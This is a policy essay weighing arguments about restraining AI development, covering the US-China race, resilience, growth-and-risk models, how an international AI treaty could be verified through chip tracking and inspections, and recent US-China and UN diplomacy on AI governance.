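A country that restrains its companies may lose the lead in AI to one that does not. In the American debate the rival is usually China. Opponents of regulation argue that China will not slow down just because the United States does, so if the United States slows down alone, its lead will shrink or disappear. China would then control the most powerful AI, and would either take less care with it or use it to dominate others. On this view, American restraint increases the danger.

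How far the United States could restrain its AI development without losing its lead depends on the size of that lead. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of advanced AI, estimated that the leading country was four to eight months ahead in 2026, and that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), write that adversaries can match the best models within months. These are imprecise judgments, but both put the gap at months rather than years. The United States would almost certainly lose its lead under a plan that required it to stop alone for five years.

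Gan explains in a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), why a rival six months behind might need twelve months to draw level. In his model the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done:

follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month (δ ≈ 0.106) and at first supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy as it catches up. A follower with as much compute as the leader would depend less on copying and would catch up in 4.4 months. Gan derives the 81% from an assumed lag of six months and the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year to catch up, not from measurement.

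If diffusion matters anywhere near that much, the premise that China would carry on regardless is only partly true. American progress would be speeding up Chinese progress, so an American slowdown would slow China too, though not enough to preserve the lead indefinitely. Some kinds of regulation can also slow the follower. Gan finds that the lead lasts longer if the leader can reduce the follower's own research or the diffusion of knowledge to it. Restrictions on chip exports aim to reduce the follower's research, and a law requiring American laboratories to protect their models from theft would reduce diffusion.

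Some of Gan's results support the opponents of regulation. When the follower keeps racing, two domestic rules lower the leader's probability of causing a catastrophe but raise the probability for the world. One rule caps the risk a company may run each month, and the other makes companies use older models for their AI research. Both slow the leader most near the end, when models are most capable, so a less careful follower can catch up at the most dangerous stage. Gan contrasts them with rules that reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, which spread the delay over the whole period. He calls all his numbers illustrative, but they show that a rule can reduce risk at home while increasing it globally.

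The race argument also depends on how the leading country uses its lead. If losing control of AI would kill everyone, it would do so whichever country built it. A lead then improves humanity's chances of survival only if the leader at some point uses it to be more careful than the rival would have been. Someone unwilling to use any of the lead for safety may have a good argument about national power, but not one about survival. The race argument is strong against a long halt by one country and much weaker against using a few months of the lead for tests.

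### Restriction and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about runaway machines than about people who use AI for terrorism, hacking, political manipulation or profit at others' expense. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they reject nonproliferation, by which they mean policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. Examples include licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

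Nonproliferation works only if restrictions on access to capable models hold everywhere. Methods for building these models are already widely known, and the cost of training keeps falling. If someone steals a restricted model, or a technical breakthrough lets many groups build their own, a society that relied on the restrictions will have few other defences. Restriction also concentrates power in the companies that keep access. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover, which they would build by strengthening many separate defences.

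Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies repaired their software faster and paid outsiders to report flaws. Programmers then built and freely released automatic tools that find flaws far faster than any person can. Attackers could use these tools too, but defenders could use them better because they had fuller access to their own systems. The change was rough, and Kapoor and Narayanan recall 15-year-olds bringing down leading shopping sites and search engines.

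Biology is a harder case, because nobody can repair a human body as quickly as a web browser. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances. These measures are sensible and would also help against attackers who never use AI, but they are still regulation, with the burden moved from AI companies to laboratory suppliers. They therefore give little support to someone who opposes government control in general.

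Attackers may also adopt AI faster than defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor say organisations are slow to adopt it because they have to change how they work, and they concede that attackers can skip that process. A hospital may need months to start using a new defensive tool, while a criminal may need only an afternoon. This is a reason to delay general release, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare. The argument for resilience therefore counts against permanent restriction but fits well with a short delay. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. If it is right, defenders would have even less time.

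Belrose argues that a pause should be judged as real governments would impose it, not in its ideal form, and a similar test applies to resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate, and that the US government is bad at this. A resilience programme may well work better than a clumsy restriction, but perhaps only if it is run well.

The two authors divide policies into those that would help whatever AI becomes and those that would help only if AI remains a normal technology. The first group includes duties to report accidents, protection for whistleblowers and transparency about high-stakes systems. The second includes open models and competition between developers, because these could make a superintelligence harder to control. The authors recommend the second group for now, with caution and a readiness to change course. They oppose licences and bans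 but support several other rules.

### Stagnation as a risk

Restrictions on technology could also raise the total risk by keeping humanity in a dangerous period for longer. Peter Thiel's fear of stagnation is partly religious and political, but economists have a more precise version. Leopold Aschenbrenner explains it in plain language in *The Risks of Stagnation*, an article in Works in Progress. Humanity already has nuclear weapons and other ways to destroy itself. If growth stopped now, people would live with these dangers until one of them ended in disaster. Growth may increase the danger at first, but it also makes people rich enough to pay for safety.

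Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, set this out mathematically. They describe the danger at any moment by a hazard rate δ, the chance per year of an existential catastrophe given that none has happened yet. The sum of the hazard over all future time is the cumulative risk X, and the probability that humanity survives is e^(−X). In the simplest version, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A:

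X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

dA/dt is the speed at which technology advances. Each level of technology adds to X its hazard divided by the speed at which humanity passes through it. If people pass through a dangerous range twice as fast, that range adds half as much to X. If technology stops for good at a level where the hazard is above zero, X grows without limit and the probability of survival falls to zero.

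If slow growth carries a hazard of 1% a year for 50 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.5 and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. If faster growth doubles the annual hazard to 2% but ends the danger after 10 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.2 and the probability is about 18%. In this example, the faster path is much safer overall despite its higher annual hazard.

It is safer only because the danger then ends or falls a long way. The next table covers both paths for the full 50 years.

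| Path | Cumulative risk | Probability of catastrophe in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Slow: 1% a year throughout | 0.50 | 39% |
| Fast: 2% for 10 years, then none | 0.20 | 18% |
| Fast: 2% for 10 years, then 0.75% | 0.50 | 39% |
| Fast: 2% for 10 years, then 1% | 0.60 | 45% |
| Fast: 2% throughout | 1.00 | 63% |

If the hazard after the first decade stays above 0.75% a year, the fast path is worse over this period, so the argument for it needs a reason to expect the danger to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that a richer society gains less from each extra dollar of consumption and has more to lose from dying, so it gives up a larger share of its consumption for safety. Economists call a rise and fall in danger like this a Kuznets curve, and some of them find a similar pattern in pollution, which grows with early industry and shrinks when people are rich enough to care about clean air.

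Even in theory, the risk is not guaranteed to fall. Aschenbrenner warned in the original paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, that if risk grows fast enough with the size of the economy, and research yields less and less, an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avert. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that poor coordination could also keep the risk from falling, and its calculations include a case in which the hazard keeps rising with consumption. In an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's paper, one participant objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. The race argument relies on the same fear. An opponent of regulation who uses it and also argues that growth will reduce the risk has to explain why governments too frightened of China to accept a safety rule today will choose safety freely when they are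 richer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster growth is disastrous. Safety policy improves on a fixed timetable, regardless of technology, so the hazard t years from now is A ÷ (1 + t)², where A is the level of technology. If technology grows as the square root of (1 + t), the cumulative risk is 2 and humanity survives with a probability of about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and the probability of survival is zero. Many supporters of AI regulation fear this second case, in which technology advances too fast for safety policy to keep up.

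The result also changes if the danger comes from making a discovery instead of from having the technology afterwards. For example, a laboratory takes a risk when it trains an AI with unknown abilities, and training it sooner doesn't reduce that risk. If the danger is strictly proportional to the speed of progress, a faster pace has no direct effect on the total risk. If running many risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another, a faster pace can increase it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner still conclude, in the December 2025 version of their paper, that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

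They argue that someone who cares only about survival should prefer faster AI development if AI will soon speed up technology across the board, if the danger comes mainly from the state of technology or rises not much faster than the speed of progress, and if policymakers will balance consumption and safety well. They add that their result has no bearing on how strictly governments should regulate the use of AI or whether governments should slow particular parts of its development. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, ignored that limit when it used the paper to argue that pausing does not reduce a danger that already exists.

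A pause that binds a few AI laboratories would not stop work on vaccines or cleaner energy, so it would endanger lives only by prolonging other dangers that AI would have removed in the meantime. If those dangers amount to 0.1% a year, a one-year pause lowers the chance of survival by at most about 0.1 percentage points, and it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than that. If they amount to 1% a year, the pause must lower the risk from AI by about one percentage point. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) sets out the same case for acceleration, but concludes from the wider economic literature that safety may deserve more weight than faster growth, other things being equal.

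### What delay would buy

Whether a pause lowers the risk from AI by several points, by a tenth of a point or not at all depends on what people learn during it. Gan distinguishes the danger of using a model of a given capability, which accumulates every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how far capability advances. A slower pace spreads the same advances over more months, so it increases the total danger if people learn nothing new. Safety research reduces both dangers at every later stage, so a delay that produces enough of it lowers the total.

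Gan's scenario takes its starting figures from the AI Futures Project. In it, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Danger rises steeply with capability, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. Delay therefore improves safety most in those months, which is also when it is most likely to let a rival catch up in a race.

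Gan considers a laboratory that spends more on safety before following the old schedule, and finishes no more than a year late. If safety research is productive enough, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose about 13% of the value of five years of service. That condition is important because the laboratory must halve the danger of its final model nearly six times to keep the monthly danger under a cap of roughly 1%. With all its compute devoted to safety, this would take at least 17 of the 30 available months at the assumed productivity. At half that productivity, it would take more than 34 months, and no rule could meet both the cap and the deadline.

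Belrose's claim that researchers learn little from weak models is in effect a claim about this number. If she is right, safety work done before stronger models exist is worth much less than Gan assumes in the main calculation, and the laboratory would do better to advance in small steps and study each one. Dario Amodei of Anthropic disagrees, and thinks current models let safety researchers achieve much more than they could a few years earlier. Gan sees this as grounds for optimism, but points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

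## Could a worldwide AI agreement be enforced?

A worldwide agreement would answer the race argument, because no country could use another's pause to catch up. Many opponents think such an agreement could never hold. They argue that rival powers will not give up a military or economic advantage, and that some governments that do sign will cheat. They expect inspectors to miss the cheating, because code and computer chips are much harder to monitor than uranium. The agreement would then restrain only honest governments and let the others take the lead.

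The argument depends mostly on the claim about inspection. A government has more reason to sign if it can see that other governments comply, and less reason to cheat if it expects its rivals to find out.

### Thierer's evidence

Thierer argues that rivals will not sign, citing campaigns against weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Russia said it would not comply with a ban, the United States would accept only a code of conduct, and Australia, Israel and Britain were also opposed. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and India, refused to sign the 1997 treaty against landmines. In 2025, two years after his study, five European countries that border Russia began to leave that treaty, which fits his view that threatened governments will not accept limits on themselves.

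A landmine, however, serves the army that lays it, whereas an AI that escaped human control would endanger the country that built it along with everyone else. A government would therefore have a selfish reason to sign a treaty, but only if it believed the warnings, so uncertainty about the danger makes a treaty harder to negotiate as well as to justify.

Thierer's main example of cheating is the Soviet Union. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, and immediately began developing them in secret on a massive scale. South Africa and Iraq also ignored the convention.

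He also doubts that governments can control compute. Powerful AI depends on digital code, which is intangible, and he cites a 2016 article to argue that people can do AI research at home on ordinary computers. Governments are also trying to acquire more computing power. In March 2023, the month of the pause letter, Britain announced £900 million for AI computing, including a supercomputer able to run large models. Official budgets leave out secret spending.

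The point about home computers was already out of date for frontier AI, which needs thousands of specialised chips. The spending shows that governments want more computing power, but not that they would refuse a limit that also bound their rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union were still spending heavily on new missiles when they first agreed to limit them in 1972.

### What earlier treaties achieved

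The Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspectors. Governments negotiated for years over adding them, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Ten years later a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described a secret biological weapons programme in which tens of thousands of people worked. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Thierer's best example therefore shows that a country can hide a large weapons programme when nobody checks, which is a reason to insist on verification in an AI treaty.

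Nuclear inspectors have also missed cheating. During the 1980s the IAEA regularly checked the uranium that Iraq had declared, while Iraqi engineers worked on a bomb programme elsewhere. Inspectors uncovered it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA then drew up an additional protocol that gives its staff wider access to undeclared sites, and most countries have accepted it. Inspectors did detect cheating in North Korea, where their laboratory tests showed in 1992 that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006, because no other government was willing to accept the consequences of stopping it.

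Even so, nuclear weapons have spread far less than many people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and in 2026 nine do. The treaty is not the only reason, since bombs are expensive and many countries rely on American protection. Still, it is too harsh to call nonproliferation "always more dream than practical program", as a scholar quoted by Thierer does.

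| Treaty | What inspectors check | How others discovered cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (1968) | Declared nuclear material, and further sites in countries that accept the additional protocol | Iraq: inspections after a lost war. North Korea: laboratory tests | Nine countries have nuclear weapons |
| Chemical (1993) | Destruction of declared weapons, and chemical factories | Syria: samples and other evidence from attacks | Members had destroyed all declared stocks by 2023, but Syria used sarin after joining |
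| Biological (1972) | Nothing | Soviet Union: a defector | Nobody can say reliably how many secret programmes exist |

AI falls between the nuclear and biological cases. Training a frontier model takes scarce equipment, large buildings and a lot of electricity, as enriching uranium does. Research into better algorithms (the methods by which a model learns) is more like biology, because a small team can do it in an ordinary office and store the results on a memory stick. An agreement that limits large training runs is therefore much easier to verify than one that limits research on algorithms.

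### How inspectors could check AI training

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a treaty would ideally ban dangerous AI directly, but people don't yet understand the dangers well enough to write such a ban. Inspectors would instead have to check something simpler, that nobody is using chips for large training runs. They would first exclude hardware that could not support such a run, such as personal computers, and then check the rest.

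To enforce a worldwide agreement, governments must know where the AI chips are. Very few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest circuits. Governments could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to its buyer. Chips already sold are harder to find, and a government that hid some of them would gain a head start no matter how carefully everyone tracked the new ones.

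*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes ways to find a hidden data centre. Satellites can photograph a suspicious building, and infrared images can show the heat it gives off. Data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records may reveal a buyer who has not declared a site. News reports and social media posts might reveal a construction site. Any of these clues could lead to an inspection. Inspectors could also visit declared sites during construction to check for secret rooms, as nuclear inspectors already do.

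Operators would also have to report what they use their chips for. Some reports would look suspicious, such as a leading AI company's claim that it had spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

Inspections are also a problem because companies will not want foreign officials near their trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests inspecting only the largest clusters and limiting each visit to a random selection of chips or racks, to check whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring equipment. Random checks can be efficient. If an operator had tampered with 1% of the devices, inspectors who examined 300 of them would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

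Rival governments have never tried this whole system on one another. Devices for remotely verifying what a chip is doing are at an early stage, so inspectors would at first need regular physical access. According to the same 2025 study of four institutions, the IAEA agreed its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. Soviet objections to on-site inspection had held up arms control for years, and the first agreements relied on satellites, aerial photographs and other means each side could use from outside.

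American export controls are a partial test of chip tracking, with mixed results. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on 16 November 2026 because Chinese organisations could rent computing power from data centres abroad. A register of chip locations would not show who is using the chips. China is also building its own chip industry. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks it is "probably many years behind", but if it catches up, Western suppliers' records will cover less of the world's computing power.

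### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed proposal for a worldwide halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky cofounded. It explains how a halt would work in much more detail than *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft moratorium based partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades.

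The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. A technical body would coordinate the inspections. The rules depend on the total number of calculations used in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
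| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The draft's upper limit would be strict enough to prohibit anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialized systems, such as self-driving cars.

Under one proposed agreement, any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check whether chips in these facilities were training new models or only running existing ones. Intelligence agencies and police would search for older chips by following supply chains, watching power consumption, encouraging whistleblowers and demanding inspections of suspect sites.

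Governments outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. A country that tried to build superintelligence would face diplomatic pressure, then economic sanctions. If those failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work. Scher and colleagues compare this to past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements, so these means could presumably include sabotage or an attack.

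The restrictions would end once AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. The suggested conditions include years of success solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, and a globally monitored project to build advanced AI cautiously.

### Cheaper training and scattered chips

Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research that would make general AI models more capable. They say this is normally a bad idea but see no alternative, because a limit on compute becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. They use an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. Developers could then train a model without permission that is as capable as one the treaty originally prohibited.

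Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, and another jump of that size would use up nearly two of those four years at once. A different kind of AI might need far less computing power from the start, and Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would fail if such an AI succeeded.

The research ban would be the hardest part of the draft to enforce. Its supporters argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence services. But the Soviet government kept its germ weapons programme, which also employed tens of thousands of people, largely hidden for some 17 years. A dictatorship that controls where its scientists live and travel could probably hide a much smaller group of programmers.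 Leaks are more likely in the United States, so the ban might bind Americans more tightly than their rivals, as opponents fear.

Developers are also learning to spread training over many small clusters instead of one big one, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats as a challenge to detection. The draft's limits show why. Suppose that an H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, roughly half its peak speed in the low-precision arithmetic common in AI. A cluster of 16 would then reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. A hundred such clusters, hidden in ordinary buildings and costing about $50 million in all, could together reach 10²⁴ in about a week, plus the time lost exchanging large amounts of data over slow connections. How much time that would add is an open question, and the answer could determine whether the limit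 of 16 chips is low enough.

A large monitored data centre poses the same difficulty. In a facility with 100,000 chips, 1% of the chips could complete a prohibited run in about 12 days, so inspectors would have to be accurate and quick. Raising the limits would make verification easier, because anyone cheating would need more chips for longer, but it would also allow more capable models. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

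### Penalties and political will

Detecting a violation helps only if somebody then acts, as the North Korean case showed. Sanctions might stop a small country, which could not easily buy advanced chips without American or Chinese consent. They would have much less effect on the United States and China, which would lead the Executive Council, and an armed attack on either could start a nuclear war. If one of them cheated, the main penalty would be that the other also resumed work. That deters cheating only if inspectors find it early enough for the other side to catch up.

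Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could break their draft agreement openly and move fast, because it leaves existing chips in service so that people can keep using AI. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give other countries a decade or more to respond, but they judged that too costly to propose.

They also acknowledge that their plan would delay useful inventions, give up the American lead, impose losses on industry and investors, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also create some openings for authoritarian government, though they think a race to superintelligence would create more. They do not think the resilience Narayanan and Kapoor prefer could replace a halt, because some weapons may always be easier to use than to defend against.

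An imperfect agreement could still gain time. Scher and colleagues estimate that China would probably need about six months to catch up if the United States paused alone, but that if China joined the pause and nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. A secret project would also have fewer published advances to copy. Opponents are right that some cheating is inevitable, but they need to show that the cheats would move fast enough to cancel the benefit.

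No government backs the draft. It said that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt, and it proposed starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### The US-China dialogue

The two governments have since taken a small step of that kind. President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI safeguards in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In September, officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in the United States, China's commerce ministry confirmed (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

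On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' statements, which differ mainly in what they call the dialogue. The Americans call it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and the Chinese call it the AI Dialogue. Neither statement contains a limit on AI development or a right of inspection.

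An incident channel needs rules before it can work. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the agreement defined an "incident" and who would staff each end of the line. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on when to notify each other. Even a hotline, which Thierer favours, may therefore depend on the kind of domestic reporting law that many opponents of regulation resist.

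Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Trump said that at least minimal safeguards would be good. When a reporter asked what that meant, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* (iDNES.cz).

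The next day Bessent said the two leaders had reached a more specific agreement, that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI and that no major operation should begin without a person's involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Such a promise would also be very hard to verify, because an outside observer cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's.

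These events disprove the claim that the rivals will not talk, but they are much weaker evidence against the claim that neither will accept limits. The new American chip restrictions came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Trump still opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the news agency AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September result may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

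Talks can lead to limits, but in the Cold War this took a long time. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and first limited their long-range missiles in 1972. They did not agree to inspect each other's missile sites until 1987.

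## Why do some governments refuse international oversight?

An AI treaty would need governments willing to answer to an outside body, even if inspectors could enforce it. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, refuses, and its officials cite sovereignty, the principle that each state makes the law on its own territory. This objection would remain even if satellites and chip registers could verify compliance perfectly.

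The main spokesman for this view is Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* quotes his speech to the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, in which he rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He gave a fuller version in New Delhi the following February, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). There he made four independent claims: that AI rules should be local, that bureaucracy slows the spread of AI, that central control invites tyranny, and that other countries should build on American AI systems.

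### The American position

Kratsios argues that AI policy must be "local" to serve the needs of particular people, so each country should write its own. But he also told the summit that AI needs rules to earn the public's trust, and he favours updating existing laws for each sector and use. By "local" he seems to mean national, since the Trump administration wants to override many American state laws on AI.

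The case for purely local rules is reasonable for many uses of AI. Countries disagree about what a school may record about a child, for example, and the UN doesn't need to settle the matter. The case is much weaker for a catastrophe that crosses borders. If a laboratory in one country lost control of a dangerous system, people everywhere could suffer because of a law they had no part in making. Kratsios avoids this problem by giving the danger little weight. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* (2025), an analysis by the Washington research organisation CSIS, he told the Security Council that existential risk was an "ideological fixation". His case for purely local rules therefore depends on the same disputed judgment about probability as the case against a ban.

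He also says that slow adoption is the main obstacle to AI's benefits, and that central bureaucracies slow it further. He fears that the world could abandon AI for decades, as he thinks it did nuclear power. But national governments and voters made most of the decisions to abandon nuclear power. Italy, for example, closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987. The IAEA cannot order any country to close a reactor, and one of its official purposes is to promote nuclear energy.

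Kratsios warned about tyranny in only two sentences, saying that obsessions with risk become excuses for centralisation and make it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control". He did not explain who would do this, or how an international forum would come to hold so much power.

Kratsios's last claim also promotes American technology. He defined sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology", which in practice means American chips and models in a country's own data centres. He announced financing from several US agencies and a new World Bank fund, along with technical volunteers from the Peace Corps. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department will include partner countries' own AI companies in its export packages. According to CSIS, the strategic purpose is to spread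 American standards along with American systems, so that the United States will not need a treaty to set them.

Countries that buy American AI would own the equipment but still depend on Washington for new chips and models. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites an article in which Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution argued that a US embargo on Anthropic's latest models had badly damaged the administration's hopes of exporting AI. The American offer may still suit a country that needs AI for its hospitals, but it gives that country no say over how American laboratories handle dangerous models.

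Earlier American governments supported some international cooperation on AI. According to CSIS, the United States endorsed AI principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, during Trump's first presidency, and led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. In 2025, however, it told the Assembly's disarmament committee that efforts to control AI through global bodies were "counterproductive".

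The US government still uses international arrangements that it can shape. It leads Pax Silica, a group with 24 signatories that aims to secure supplies of chips and rare earths, and it has opened a dialogue on AI with China. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that Trump offered in 2025 to develop an AI system to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. By making that offer, his administration accepted that some dangers need checks across borders.

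### What the UN bodies can do

The United States objects mainly to two bodies that the UN General Assembly created without a vote in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and write an annual report that summarises and analyses existing research. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes its mandate, which is to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and encourage open discussion. Neither body can make rules, inspect laboratories or impose fines.

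In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, though Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), the American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She accused the UN of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

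The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) relays its main warning, that policymakers need evidence to govern AI but it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. Yoshua Bengio, one of the two co-chairs, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Even so, Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) compares the panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has summarised climate science for decades while every government still decides its own energy policy.

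The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The meeting produced a co-chairs' summary of the discussion. The next session is in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised a third.

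"Centralized control" does not accurately describe either body. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that at the Security Council in September 2026, Kratsios urged governments to build their own expertise and to focus international cooperation on sharing best practices. That is close to what the General Assembly told the Dialogue to do.

Kratsios has a better argument, which is that such bodies may lead to global governance. He told the same meeting that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards" it, as dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, does want more than dialogue. He called for "coherent global regulatory frameworks" in a speech included in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*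 (2025). A year later he proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has no power to create an international AI regulator. General Assembly resolutions on such matters are only recommendations, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. The Security Council can impose binding decisions on every country, but the United States can veto them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, quotes Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, as saying that finding agreement among its 193 members was "almost impossible". A UN forum could therefore regulate American laboratories only with American consent. Opponents can still worry that a later American president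 might give that consent, but the decision would remain with the United States.

In November 2026 Russia submitted a draft resolution on the two bodies to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reports that the draft affirms a central role for the UN in discussing AI and that Brazil, China and India voted for it. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it.

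The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which follows a UN press release, reports 47 abstentions, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* reports 42. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Creation of the panel and the Dialogue | No vote | No vote | No vote |
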